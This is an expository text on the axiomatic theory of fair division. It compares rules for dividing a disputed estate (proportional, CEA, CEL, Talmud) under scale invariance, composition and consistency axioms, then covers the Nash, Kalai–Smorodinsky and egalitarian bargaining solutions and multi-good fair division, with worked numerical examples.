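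Moulin (2000), in *Priority Rules and Other Asymmetric Rationing Methods*, interprets scale invariance as independence of the measurement unit. Read that way, the axiom is hard to reject, since nobody's share should depend on whether a court keeps its books in dollars or cents. But Thomson's 2014 survey calls this interpretation erroneous, and credits the correction to an earlier work of Thomson's and to Marchant's *Scale invariance and similar invariance conditions for bankruptcy problems* (2008).

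A rule that guarantees a fixed minimum before dividing proportionally shows what goes wrong. With a minimum of 30 dollars, the estate of 200 dollars gives awards of about 45, 67 and 88 dollars. If the court switches to cents, the claims, the estate and the minimum are all multiplied by 100. The awards are then about 4,510, 6,667 and 8,824 cents, which is the same money, so the rule doesn't depend on the unit.

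The division does depend on the size of the problem. If the claims and the estate really are a hundred times larger, the minimum is still 30 dollars, and the awards are about 3,343, 6,667 and 9,990 dollars. This is close to the proportional division, because 30 dollars hardly matters at this scale. Scale invariance would require 4,510, 6,667 and 8,824 dollars. The axiom therefore goes beyond a change of currency, which only redescribes the same problem, because it ties the division of a small estate to the division of a large one.

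Equal-sacrifice taxes, which take the same amount of utility from everyone, are another example. According to Stovall (2019), requiring such a tax to be independent of scale is equivalent to assuming that every agent has the same constant relative risk aversion, meaning that a one per cent rise in income always lowers the value of the next dollar by the same percentage. The requirement therefore assumes more about people's utility than a change of currency could justify.

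Still, one argument for scale invariance is that a rule which depends on absolute size needs a reference amount that the claims problem does not supply (Schlegel 2026, *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*). A judge who knows only the claims and the estate has no reason to guarantee 30 dollars rather than 40. The argument no longer applies where a reference amount exists. For example, people need a certain quantity of food whatever the size of the harvest. Schlegel also notes that most tax schedules in use are not scale invariant.

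*Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* derives the fixed minimum from two axioms, so the minimum is not arbitrary. The first axiom requires that every agent receive at least the minimum, or their full claim if that is smaller. The second requires that agents whose claims exceed the minimum cannot gain as a group by shifting claims among themselves while keeping each claim above it. Anyone who finds both axioms reasonable for food or medicine should reject scale invariance in those cases.

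### When the endowment changes after the division

Suppose a court divides 300 among the three agents and then discovers that the estate is only 200. It can cancel the division and divide 200 afresh, or it can treat the awards it has announced as the new claims and divide 200 among those. Composition down requires both procedures to give the same result. If *r*(*c*, *E*) denotes the awards for claims *c* and endowment *E*, then for every smaller endowment *E′*,

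*r*(*c*, *E′*) = *r*(*r*(*c*, *E*), *E′*).

Composition up applies when the estate turns out to be larger. The court has divided 200 and finds another 100. It can start again with 300, or it can let the agents keep what they have, reduce their claims by those amounts, and divide the extra 100 among the reduced claims. For every larger endowment *E′*, the axiom requires

*r*(*c*, *E′*) = *r*(*c*, *E*) + *r*(*c* − *r*(*c*, *E*), *E′* − *E*).

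CEL satisfies both. It divides 300 into 0, 100 and 200. If these awards become the claims and only 200 is available, agents 2 and 3 lose 50 each, so the awards are 0, 50 and 150, the same as when CEL divides 200 using the original claims. In the other direction, CEL first divides 200 into 0, 50 and 150, which leaves claims of 100, 150 and 150. It then divides the extra 100 into 0, 50 and 50, for totals of 0, 100 and 200, the same as when it divides 300 at once.

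The Talmud rule fails composition down and composition up. With claims of 100, 200 and 300, it divides 300 into 50, 100 and 150, half of each claim. If those awards become the claims, half the total claims falls from 300 to 150, and the rule divides 200 into 25, 62½ and 112½. Under the original claims, it divides 200 into 50, 75 and 75, so it fails composition down. For composition up, if the agents first receive 50, 75 and 75, their remaining claims are 50, 125 and 225. The rule then divides an extra 100 into 25, 37½ and 37½, for totals of 75, 112½ and 112½, but it divides 300 at once into 50, 100 and 150.

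| Rule | 200 afresh | 300, then cut to 200 | 300 afresh | 200, then 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33⅓, 66⅔, 100 | same | 50, 100, 150 | same |
| CEA | 66⅔, 66⅔, 66⅔ | same | 100, 100, 100 | same |
| CEL | 0, 50, 150 | same | 0, 100, 200 | same |
| Sequential priority | 100, 100, 0 | same | 100, 200, 0 | same |
| Talmud | 50, 75, 75 | 25, 62½, 112½ | 50, 100, 150 | 75, 112½, 112½ |
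| Random arrival | 33⅓, 83⅓, 83⅓ | 33⅓, 58⅓, 108⅓ | 50, 100, 150 | 55.6, 122.2, 122.2 |

Composition down and composition up are dual, so a self-dual rule satisfies both or neither. Each also implies resource monotonicity. Under composition down, the rule divides a smaller endowment by treating the awards from the larger one as claims, and no award can exceed a claim. Under composition up, a larger endowment only adds to the awards from the smaller one.

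Thomson's survey describes composition down in terms of paths of awards. If the path for claims *c* passes through a division *x*, then up to that point it must match the path for claims equal to *x*. The paths therefore form a tree whose branches never meet again after they split. The Talmud rule violates this condition. Its path for claims of 100, 200 and 300 passes through 50, 100 and 150, and along it all three agents share equally until they have 50 each. But when the claims themselves are 50, 100 and 150, the agents share equally only until they have 25 each.

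Under the Talmud rule, the agents disagree about how the court should handle the cut from 300 to 200. Agent 3 would like it to treat the announced division as a set of claims, and the other two would like it to start again. A rule that satisfies composition down avoids this dispute because both methods give the same awards. But a defender of the Talmud rule can reply that an award announced by mistake was never a debt, so the court should always start again.

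That reply isn't available for composition up, since the agents have actually received their first instalment. The defender has to argue instead that a remaining claim of 50 differs from an original claim of 50. The fixed minimum raises the same issue. With a minimum of 30, the rule satisfies composition down but not composition up. After dividing 200, it gives everyone another 30 out of the extra 100, which brings the totals to about 76, 100 and 124, whereas dividing 300 all at once gives about 59, 100 and 141. The agents seem to have had their minimum already, but the reduced claims contain no record of it. Composition up treats the unpaid part of a claim like any other claim, much as consistency treats the remaining agents as though there had never been any others.

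### Moulin's theorem

Moulin shows that the rules satisfying consistency, scale invariance and the two composition axioms sort the potential agents into priority classes. Each class receives nothing until the classes ahead of it have their claims in full. Within a class of three or more agents, the rule is the proportional rule or a weighted version of CEA or CEL. A class of two agents allows more rules.

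Under weighted CEA, agents receive equal awards per unit of weight until they reach their full claims. Suppose agents 2 and 3 form the top class and agent 2 has twice the weight of agent 3. From the estate of 200 they get 133⅓ and 66⅔, and agent 1 gets nothing until the estate exceeds 500. A court could use such a rule to favour secured creditors over unsecured ones, or poorer creditors over richer ones with the same claims.

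The list has no weighted proportional rule because these rules violate both composition axioms, as Thomson (2006) shows in *A Characterization of a Family of Rules for the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*. Suppose two agents claim 6 and 2, and the second agent's claim counts double. An endowment of 6 gives them 4 and 2, since the second agent's claim is then met in full. If the endowment falls to 4 and these awards become the claims, doubling the second makes them equal, and the agents get 2 each. Dividing the 4 according to the original claims instead uses the ratio 6 to 4 and gives them 2.4 and 1.6.

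The theorem depends heavily on consistency, because scale invariance and the composition axioms alone allow many rules for two agents. One such rule favours the smaller claimant. If the larger claim is at most twice the smaller, the agents share equally at first, and then the larger claimant gets two units for each unit the smaller gets, with the switch timed so that both reach their full claims together. If the larger claim is more than twice the smaller, the two-to-one split applies from the start, until the smaller claimant has received its full claim and drops out.

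This rule fails when a third agent arrives. Suppose the claims are 200, 300 and 1,000, and the endowment is the amount at which agent 1 receives 150.

- Agents 1 and 2 share equally until each has 100. Agent 1's next 50 brings agent 2 another 100, so agent 2 holds 200.
- Agent 3 gets twice as much as agent 1, so agent 3 holds 300.
- Agent 3 also gets twice as much as agent 2, so agent 3 holds 400.

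No division satisfies all three comparisons, so the rule has no consistent extension. Thomson's proof of Moulin's theorem shows in general which two-agent paths can be combined into a consistent rule. The proportional rule, CEA and CEL avoid this problem because a single parameter sets everyone's award.

Adding equal treatment of equals leaves exactly three rules: proportional, CEA and CEL. When two agents each claim 100 and divide 100, each must get 50, so neither can have priority over the other or a larger weight. All agents are therefore in one class, with equal weights. The class has at least three potential agents, so the additional rules for two-agent classes don't apply.

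The theorem holds only if the good is divisible. If the good comes in whole units, Moulin shows that only sequential priority satisfies consistency and the two composition axioms, even without assuming scale invariance. Equal treatment is then impossible because two agents cannot share a single unit.

### Without scale invariance

A fixed minimum or a tax threshold can be reasonable, so it matters how much of Moulin's theorem depends on scale invariance. In *Asymmetric rules for claims problems without homogeneity*, Chambers (2006) characterizes the rules that satisfy the two composition axioms, without requiring any other axiom, and calls them difference rules.

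For two agents, a difference rule can be drawn using a curve that rises in both coordinates and bends in only one direction. For given claims, the path of awards is the piece of the curve whose horizontal and vertical extents equal the two claims, shifted so that its lower end is at zero. Any initial part of this piece is also a piece of the curve, which gives composition down, and so is any final part, which gives composition up. A general difference rule may use several such curves for different ranges of relative claims.

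Chambers also found a family of consistent rules of this kind, the logarithmic-proportional rules, which treat agents with equal claims differently. According to Schlegel, Chambers conjectured that symmetry would again leave only the proportional rule, CEA and CEL. Schlegel's paper disproves the conjecture. Instead of three isolated rules, it finds a continuous family that runs from CEA to CEL through the proportional rule. Schlegel reports that the proof ideas came from AI models made by Anthropic and OpenAI.

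Each rule in the family has a parameter θ. When θ is finite and not zero, agent *i*'s award *xᵢ* solves

exp(θ*xᵢ*) − 1 = λ(exp(θ*cᵢ*) − 1),

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and balances the awards with the endowment. The rule transforms each claim, takes the same fraction λ of every transformed claim, and transforms the results back into awards. As θ approaches zero the transformation disappears and the rule becomes proportional. As θ tends to minus infinity the rule approaches CEA, and as it tends to plus infinity the rule approaches CEL.

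If exp(100θ) = 2 in the running example, θ is about 0.0069 and the transformed claims are 1, 3 and 7. For the estate of 200, λ is about 0.176 and the awards are about 23, 61 and 116, which lie between the proportional and CEL divisions. Reversing the sign of θ gives awards of about 43, 70½ and 86½, between the proportional and CEA divisions. In general, a lower θ gives a more equal division, so in taxation, where the awards are after-tax incomes, it gives a more progressive tax.

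These rules satisfy composition down because taking a fraction λ of a transformed claim and then a fraction μ of the result is the same as taking the fraction λμ once. They satisfy composition up because the losses have the same form, with −θ in place of θ and 1 − λ in place of λ.

The converse is harder. Schlegel proves that every rule satisfying consistency, equal treatment and both composition axioms belongs to the family. In the main case, where every agent with a positive claim always gets something but never the full claim until the endowment covers all of them, composition down lets the proof apply a theorem of Young's from 1988. It says that the rule takes an equal sacrifice from everyone according to some utility function *U* of awards. By duality, composition up gives a second utility function *V*, for which the losses have the same property. Now raise a claim *c* by one dollar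 while keeping the sacrifice fixed. The award *x* rises by *U′*(*c*)/*U′*(*x*) and the loss rises by *V′*(*c*)/*V′*(*c* − *x*), and the two increases must add up to the dollar:

*U′*(*c*)/*U′*(*x*) + *V′*(*c*)/*V′*(*c* − *x*) = 1.

For the proportional rule, both functions are logarithms and the equation becomes *x*/*c* + (*c* − *x*)/*c* = 1. Schlegel shows that all other solutions produce the family above. In the remaining case, where some agent gets nothing or their full claim while others get part of theirs, the rule must be CEA or CEL.

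Requiring only one composition axiom would allow many more equal-sacrifice rules. For example, the rule with *U*(*x*) = −1/*x* satisfies composition down but violates composition up. With claims of 6 and 3, it divides an endowment of 5 into 3 and 2. The remaining claims are 3 and 1, so dividing another 1.25 adds 0.75 and 0.5, for totals of 3.75 and 2.5. Dividing 6.25 all at once gives about 3.89 and 2.36 instead.

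The family also shows why scale invariance leaves exactly three rules. Multiplying all the amounts by 100 has the same effect on relative awards as multiplying θ by 100. When θ is 0.0069, claims of 1, 2 and 3 on an endowment of 2 produce nearly proportional awards, while claims of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 on 20,000 produce almost exactly the CEL division of 0, 5,000 and 15,000. A scale-invariant rule therefore needs a value of θ that stays the same when multiplied by any positive number, and the only such values are zero, positive infinity and negative infinity.

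If equal treatment is also dropped, the rules again divide agents into priority classes. Within a class of three or more, agents may have different values of θ, or the class may use weighted CEA or weighted CEL. A class of two may use any difference rule that gives neither agent absolute priority. Continuity, which Young had to assume, follows from consistency and the composition axioms.

Other axioms can narrow the set of rules as scale invariance did. Schlegel shows that, among the rules satisfying consistency and both composition axioms, claimants never gain by merging their claims if and only if the rule is in the symmetric family with θ at most zero, and never gain by splitting them if and only if it is in that family with θ at least zero. Within the symmetric family, only CEA satisfies Dagan's axiom about claims above the endowment. A fixed minimum violates composition up, so anyone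 who rejects scale invariance to keep a fixed minimum must reject composition up too.

### Instalments that do not depend on their order

Composition up lets a court divide an estate in instalments, but the court must update the claims after each one. Under endowment additivity, if the estate arrives in two parts, the court divides each part using the original claims, and each claimant's two awards must add up to what they would get if the whole estate were divided at once. Chun (1988), in *The proportional solution for rights problems*, showed that only the proportional rule satisfies endowment additivity. Harless (2017), in *Endowment additivity and the weighted proportional rules for adjudicating conflicting claims*, traces this result to a 1987 paper by Moulin.

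The proof is short. With the claims fixed, each agent's award is additive in the endowment and never negative, so it must be a constant multiple of the endowment, say *kᵢE*. When the endowment equals the total claims *C*, every agent receives their full claim, so *kᵢC* = *cᵢ*. Hence agent *i* always gets *cᵢE*/*C*. The proof doesn't assume consistency, equal treatment or continuity.

Most of the axiom's strength comes from large endowments. CEA passes the test when 300 arrives as 200 and 100, since everyone gets 66⅔ and then 33⅓. But if 600 arrives as two instalments of 300, CEA gives every agent 100 from each, so agent 1 receives 200 on a claim of 100.

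Harless gives a practical argument for endowment additivity. Suppose a city and a state tax the same three residents, whose incomes are 100, 200 and 300. The city needs 200, the state needs 300, and both use CEA to divide the burden. If the city goes first, agent 1 pays it 66⅔ and then pays the state 33⅓. If the state goes first, agent 1 pays it the full 100 and pays the city nothing. Composition up ensures that everyone pays the same total either way, but the two governments must still agree on an order, and what a person owes the city depends on that order. Under endowment additivity, each government can calculate its taxes without knowing what the other does.

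Keeping the original claims also preserves information that composition up discards. Harless points out that a small claim may belong in small-claims court and a large one elsewhere, so a large claim that a debtor has mostly paid off is not equivalent to a small claim. Harless keeps the additive form but applies it only when nobody receives a full claim. With two agents, the awards must stay in a fixed ratio until one agent has a full claim. CEA meets this weaker axiom with a ratio of one to one. Weighted proportional rules meet it with other ratios, although they violate both composition axioms. Harless shows that also requiring the rule to be self-dual leaves only the proportional rule.

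## Which axioms matter when utilities are divided?

Rules for claims problems divide money or goods without regard to how much each agent benefits from a unit. In the bargaining model, which Nash introduced in 1950, a rule divides the benefits themselves. Population monotonicity and consistency can lead to different rules in bargaining. Choosing between the two axioms is unnecessary in claims problems, where the proportional rule, CEA, CEL and the Talmud rule all satisfy both.

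### The bargaining model

A bargaining problem consists of a set *S* of attainable utility lists, with one number for each agent, and the list that results if the agents fail to agree. Any agent can block an agreement. The utilities are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent preferences over lotteries, so an even chance of two outcomes has the average of their utilities. The zero and unit of each agent's scale are arbitrary, so for convenience everyone's utility from disagreement is set to zero. The set *S* is closed and bounded, and it is convex because agents can agree on a lottery. Agents can always throw utility away. A rule, usually called a solution in the bargaining literature, picks one list from every such set.

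Many rules are possible, but Thomson observes in a passage quoted in *Bargaining Solutions* (2011) that only three, with their variants, have consistently emerged from the theorems:

- The Nash solution maximizes the product of the agents' utilities.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, named after a 1975 paper by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives every agent the same fraction of the highest utility that agent could attain, and makes this fraction as large as possible.
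- The egalitarian solution gives every agent the same utility, and makes it as large as possible.

Suppose A and B share one unit of a good. A's utility equals A's share *x*, and B's utility is the square root of B's share, √(1 − *x*). The Nash solution maximizes *x*√(1 − *x*), which requires 2(1 − *x*) = *x*, so A gets 2/3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the highest utility that agent could attain. That maximum is 1 for both agents, so *x* = √(1 − *x*). Then *x*² + *x* = 1 and A gets about 0.618. The egalitarian solution gives the same division here because the two maximum utilities are equal.

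If B's utility were also equal to B's share, all three rules would give each agent half. The square root makes B averse to risk, so B would accept a quarter of the unit for certain instead of a 50% chance of getting all of it. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs 2008) uses the same utilities for a negotiation over a tariff. It cites a general result that under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, an agent gains when the opponent becomes more risk-averse.

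### Changing one agent's units

Utility-scale invariance requires that multiplying one agent's utility by a positive number not change the underlying division. Suppose A's utility doubles from *x* to 2*x*. The product of utilities doubles at every division, so the Nash solution still gives A 2/3. A's highest attainable utility also doubles, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still gives A 0.618. But the egalitarian solution requires 2*x* = √(1 − *x*), and A's share falls to about 0.39. The egalitarian solution treats a unit of A's utility as equal to a unit of B's, so the division depends on the units chosen.

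Scale invariance differs from utility-scale invariance because it concerns changes in the amounts to be divided. Suppose A and B each get utility equal to their own share, except that B has no use for more than one unit. The Nash solution divides one unit equally, but it divides four units into 3 for A and 1 for B. The proportions therefore change with the amount, even though the Nash solution satisfies utility-scale invariance. Thomson rejected the measurement-unit argument as a defence of scale invariance, but it does apply to utility-scale invariance, since rescaling one agent's utility only redescribes the same preferences.

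Nash's theorem combines this axiom with three others. Efficiency rules out a choice if another attainable list of utilities gives some agent more and nobody less. Symmetry requires equal utilities when the problem does not distinguish between the agents. Contraction independence, usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the choice stay the same when other options are removed.

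The proof for two agents starts by rescaling the utilities so that the Nash solution gives 1 to each agent. Since *S* is convex, every list in it must then add up to at most 2. If all lists that add up to at most 2 were attainable, symmetry and efficiency would require 1 for each agent. This choice is also in *S*, so by contraction independence the rule must still choose it when only the lists in *S* are attainable.

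Contraction independence is the controversial axiom. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash himself had misgivings about it, and that Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that a contraction can favour some agents. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it with individual monotonicity, under which an agent never loses from the addition of options that do not raise the others' highest attainable utilities.

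The Nash solution violates individual monotonicity. Suppose two agents can attain the utility pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (¾, ¾), as well as lotteries over them. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each agent ¾. If (1, 0.7) also becomes attainable, agent 2 can get at least as much as before at every level of agent 1's utility. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives each agent about 0.77, but the Nash solution gives agent 1 a utility of 1 and agent 2 only 0.7.

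### When a new agent arrives

Neither of the main theorems about changing populations uses contraction independence. The first concerns population monotonicity, which requires that no member of a group gain when a new agent joins, if the members could still attain exactly what they could before when the newcomer receives nothing. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989), a chapter of Thomson and Lensberg's book, bases the axiom on solidarity here too.

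Thomson (1983) proved in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies efficiency, anonymity, utility-scale invariance, continuity and population monotonicity. Efficiency must be weak here, requiring only that no attainable list of utilities give every agent more. For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 share one unit, with utilities equal to their shares, while agent 3 can have any utility up to 1 without reducing theirs. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent ½, although agent 3 could have 1.

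The example with A and B shows how the proof works. Add an agent C and construct a larger problem with these options:

- A and B can attain what they could before, while C gets nothing.
- B and C can attain the same utilities as A and B, with B in A's role and C in B's, while A gets nothing.
- C and A can do the same, with C in A's role and A in B's, while B gets nothing.
- All three can have 0.618 each.

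Lotteries over these options are also available. The problem is unchanged if A, B and C rotate positions, so anonymity requires equal utilities. In every list the utilities add up to at most three times 0.618, so by efficiency each agent gets exactly 0.618.

If C gets nothing, A and B face their original problem, because the new options give them nothing they could not already attain. Population monotonicity then implies that A and B each received at least 0.618 before C arrived, and 0.618 each is the only attainable pair of utilities that satisfies this. The Nash solution gives A about 0.667 and B about 0.577 in the original problem, but 0.618 to everyone in the larger one, so B would gain from C's arrival.

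The same construction works for any two agents after their utilities are rescaled, as utility-scale invariance allows, so that their highest attainable utilities are equal. Larger groups require more newcomers, and no two copies of the original problem can share more than one agent.

### When an agent leaves

Consistency also applies to bargaining. When some agents leave, their utilities stay fixed at what the rule gave them, and the others choose among the lists of utilities that are still attainable. For example, if A and B share the unit with C, whose utility equals C's share, and C then leaves, C's share stays fixed and A and B divide the rest.

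| Solution | A and B alone | A, B and C | A and B after C leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618, 0.382 | 0.414, 0.172, 0.414 | 0.362, 0.224 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618, 0.382 | 0.414, 0.172, 0.414 | 0.414, 0.172 |

The table shows shares of the good. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is inconsistent because it measures each person's utility against the most they could get. After C leaves with 0.414, A's highest attainable utility falls from 1 to 0.586, while B's falls only to √0.586, or 0.765. Because A's maximum falls further than B's, A's share falls.

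Terje Lensberg proved in *Stability and the Nash solution* (1988) that the Nash solution is the only one to satisfy efficiency, anonymity, utility-scale invariance and consistency, which Lensberg calls multilateral stability. The full proof is in Lensberg's 1985 thesis, *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, which also shows that efficiency needs to be assumed only for problems with one agent. Consistency extends efficiency to larger groups, because if everyone else left, the remaining agent would have to receive the most still attainable.

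The proof starts with two agents and rescales their utilities so that the Nash solution gives each of them 1. Suppose first that the boundary of *S* is straight near this point, from (1 − *δ*, 1 + *δ*) to (1 + *δ*, 1 − *δ*). Add agents to the original two to form a circle of *n*. In this larger problem, any two neighbours can attain whatever the original two could while everyone else gets 1, and lotteries over these options are also available. Rotating the agents around the circle leaves the problem unchanged, and the agents' utilities never sum to more than *n*, so anonymity and efficiency give everyone 1.

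If everyone except the original two leaves with 1, the reduced problem for those two contains *S*. Lotteries over what other pairs can do may add lists outside *S*, but Lensberg shows that they add none when *n* is at least 1 + 1/*δ*. The reduced problem is then exactly *S*, and consistency requires the rule to give each agent 1 in the original problem, as the Nash solution does. If *δ* is 0.1, the construction needs eleven agents. The number grows without limit as *δ* approaches zero, so Lensberg uses a further construction when the boundary is curved.

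The two proofs differ only in how they compare the larger problem with the original. Population monotonicity compares the original problem with what its agents could attain if the newcomers received nothing. The copies must therefore not raise anyone's highest attainable utility, so the proof makes these maximums equal. Consistency instead holds the departing agents at the utilities they received. The proof then depends on the rate at which the remaining agents can trade utility near the chosen list, and the Nash solution chooses the point where this rate is one for one after rescaling.

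Lensberg's theorem also implies that no rule satisfies population monotonicity, consistency, efficiency, anonymity and utility-scale invariance together, because only the Nash solution satisfies the last four and it violates population monotonicity. In the passage quoted in *Bargaining Solutions*, Thomson warns against reading too much into how often the Nash solution emerges. Theorists use invariance axioms to simplify problems, and the Nash solution satisfies many of them, but the monotonicity axioms behind its rivals are easier for a layperson to endorse.

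### Continuity and the number of potential agents

Both theorems assume an infinite pool of potential agents, but only Thomson's needs continuity as well.

| Theorem | Infinite pool | Finite pool of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson's (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Needs continuity | Fails even with continuity |
| Lensberg's (Nash) | Does not need continuity | Needs continuity |

Thomson's theorem needs continuity because, without it, another rule satisfies all the remaining axioms. In the earlier problem where agent 3 can have a utility of 1 without reducing the others' utilities, this rule gives the agents ½, ½ and 1. It gives the corresponding utilities in rescaled or relabelled versions of that problem, and uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution everywhere else. With only two agents, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is fully efficient, so the proof does not need continuity.

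A finite pool causes a different difficulty, because the largest group can never receive a newcomer. With only three potential agents, a rule could use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for smaller groups and a different method for all three. For each agent, this method takes the fraction of their highest attainable utility that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give them if one of the other two were absent, and keeps the smaller of the two results. It then gives the three agents fractions in proportion to these numbers, as large as the problem allows. No agent gets more than their smaller fraction, so population monotonicity holds. The rule is also continuous, and in the example it again gives ½, ½ and 1.

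Consistency has a similar gap, because no larger problem can reduce to one that involves the whole pool. In Lensberg's counterexample, three agents can attain (1, 1, 1), (1½, 1½, 0) or any lottery over the two. The Nash solution chooses (1, 1, 1). But if any one agent's utility is fixed at its level in the midpoint (1¼, 1¼, ½), the Nash solution for the other two also gives them their midpoint utilities. A rule that chose the midpoint in this problem and its rescaled or relabelled versions, and followed Nash in all others, would therefore satisfy all the theorem's axioms.

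Such a rule is discontinuous. Lensberg shows that adding continuity restores the theorem for any pool of at least three agents, even with only bilateral consistency. Thomson (2020), in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*, shows that a weaker form of continuity is enough. With only two potential agents, consistency imposes almost no restriction.

### Without utility-scale invariance

Lensberg also proves a version of the Nash theorem without utility-scale invariance. A rule satisfies efficiency, continuity and bilateral consistency if and only if it maximizes a sum of increasing functions, one for each agent's utility, and this sum has a unique maximum in every problem. Young's parametric rules for claims problems have the same form.

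Symmetry makes the function the same for everyone. Lensberg then adds homogeneity, which requires that if everyone's utility is multiplied by the same number, the chosen utilities are multiplied by it too. The function must then be −*u*^(−*ρ*)/*ρ* for some *ρ* greater than −1, or log *u* when *ρ* is zero. In the example with A and B, A's share is close to 0.75 when *ρ* is just above −1, where the rule nearly maximizes total utility. The share falls to 0.667 when *ρ* is zero, which is the Nash solution, and to about 0.647 when *ρ* is 1. As *ρ* grows without limit, the share approaches the egalitarian 0.618. Utility-scale invariance allows only *ρ* = 0, because with logarithms, rescaling an agent's utility only adds a constant to the sum.

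The egalitarian solution is not fully consistent. Suppose three agents can independently attain utilities of up to 1, 2 and 3. The egalitarian solution gives everyone 1, but after agent 1 leaves, it gives the other two 2 each. The leximin solution avoids this by making the worst-off agent as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on, so here it gives 1, 2 and 3. Lensberg proves that if individual monotonicity replaces utility-scale invariance in the theorem about Nash, only the leximin solution satisfies the axioms. But leximin is discontinuous. If the problem changes slightly so that agents 2 and 3 can gain only by taking even a tiny amount from agent 1, everyone gets about 1.

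*Population Monotonicity and the Egalitarian solution* (1989) shows that replacing utility-scale invariance with contraction independence in the theorem about the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the egalitarian solution. A later chapter of the same book, *Population Monotonicity, Weak Stability, and the Egalitarian solution* (1989), weakens consistency to allow the remaining agents to gain when others leave. Only the egalitarian solution satisfies this weaker axiom together with population monotonicity, weak efficiency, symmetry and continuity. Population monotonicity and consistency are therefore nearly compatible if a rule may compare the agents' utilities.

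### Should a rule compare welfare?

The main objection to utility-scale invariance is that fairness often depends on comparing people's utilities. Moulin gives the example of a pregnant woman and an elderly man who eat the same amount of food but are not equally nourished. Suppose she needs two units to be fully nourished, he needs one, and they have one unit between them. If utility measures nourishment, her utility is half her share of the food and his is equal to his share. Doubling her utility makes the problem symmetric, so any rule that satisfies efficiency, anonymity and utility-scale invariance must divide the food equally. She then gets a quarter of what she needs and he gets half. The egalitarian solution gives her two-thirds of the food, so each gets a third of what they need.

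Real bargainers also make comparisons. Lensberg cites experiments by Nydegger and Owen and by Roth and Malouf, in which people who knew the physical alternatives systematically violated utility-scale invariance.

Defenders of the axiom can reply that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure attitudes to risk, not nourishment or any other kind of welfare. B's square root describes how B feels about gambling for the good and doesn't show whether B needs it more than A does. If a rule equalized such numbers, an arbitrary choice of units would determine whether A got 0.618 or 0.39. Nourishment, by contrast, has a scale that means the same for everyone, so doubling one person's figure is not just a change of units. This reply is convincing where utilities represent only attitudes to risk, but it implies that the axiom is inappropriate for the food example.

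The bargaining model cannot distinguish these cases because it includes only the attainable utilities, not what they measure. Kıbrıs notes that this feature, called welfarism, has attracted criticism. Thomson accepts in *Fair Allocation Rules* that people often compare utilities when they judge distributions, but argues that we can say much more about concrete problems by working with resources and preferences instead. Preferences alone do not help the pregnant woman, since both people prefer more food. But a claims problem can represent their needs as claims of 2 and 1, and the proportional rule then gives her two-thirds of the food.

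## Which axioms conflict when there are several goods?

In the classical problem of fair division, a group owns several divisible goods in common, whereas the claims problem has one good and the bargaining model includes only utilities. Each agent has preferences over bundles, which list an amount of each good. Moulin (2016), in *Fair Division of Manna*, holds agents fully responsible for their tastes, so nobody receives compensation for expensive ones. A rule may use each agent's ranking of bundles, but it may not compare how much two agents enjoy them.

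If there is only one good and everyone wants more of it, these premises imply an equal division. With several goods, some agents could usually gain by trading after an equal division, and the axioms conflict once the division must leave no such gains.

### Efficiency, envy and equal shares

Suppose four agents jointly own four units of X and four of Y. Their utilities from *x* units of X and *y* units of Y are 9*x* + *y*, 6*x* + 4*y*, 4*x* + 6*y* and *x* + 9*y*. These numbers only describe trade-offs. Agent 1, for example, would give up to nine units of Y for one of X. Equal division gives everyone one unit of each good. It is inefficient because if agent 1 then gives agent 4 a unit of Y for a unit of X, both gain and the other two are unaffected.

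Two fairness tests apply to a single division. The equal-division lower bound requires that every agent like their bundle at least as much as an equal share of every good. Foley's no-envy test requires that no agent prefer another's bundle to their own.

If two agents both like mixtures of goods, the lower bound implies no-envy. An agent who preferred the other's bundle would also prefer the average of the two bundles to their own. That average is the equal share, so the lower bound rules this out. The implication fails with three or more agents, because an agent can do better than an equal share and still envy someone else.

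### Three efficient rules

The competitive rule, or competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, gives everyone the same imaginary budget and sets prices at which the agents' favourite affordable bundles add up to the endowment. Each agent could afford an equal share or any other agent's bundle but chose their own, so the division meets both fairness tests. In the example, X and Y have the same price. Agents 1 and 2 buy two units of X each, and agents 3 and 4 buy two units of Y each. In general, more than one division may be competitive.

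Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed a different idea in 1978, egalitarian equivalence. It requires a single reference bundle that every agent finds exactly as good as their own. There need not be enough goods to give everybody the reference bundle. Two rules combine this idea with efficiency. One uses a fraction of the endowment as the reference bundle, and the other uses a multiple of some bundle fixed in advance.

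In the example, the first rule's reference bundle is 36% of the endowment, or 1.44 units of each good. Agent 1 gets 1.6 units of X and agent 2 gets 2.4, because each values that amount at 14.4, the same as the reference bundle. Likewise, agent 4 gets 1.6 units of Y and agent 3 gets 2.4. Everyone does better than with an equal share, but agent 1 envies agent 2, who has more X and no less Y.

| Rule | Efficiency | No-envy | Lower bound | Resource monotonicity | Population monotonicity | Consistency |
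|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Everything to the first agent in a fixed order | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Competitive | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Egalitarian-equivalent, reference from the endowment | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Egalitarian-equivalent, reference fixed in advance | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

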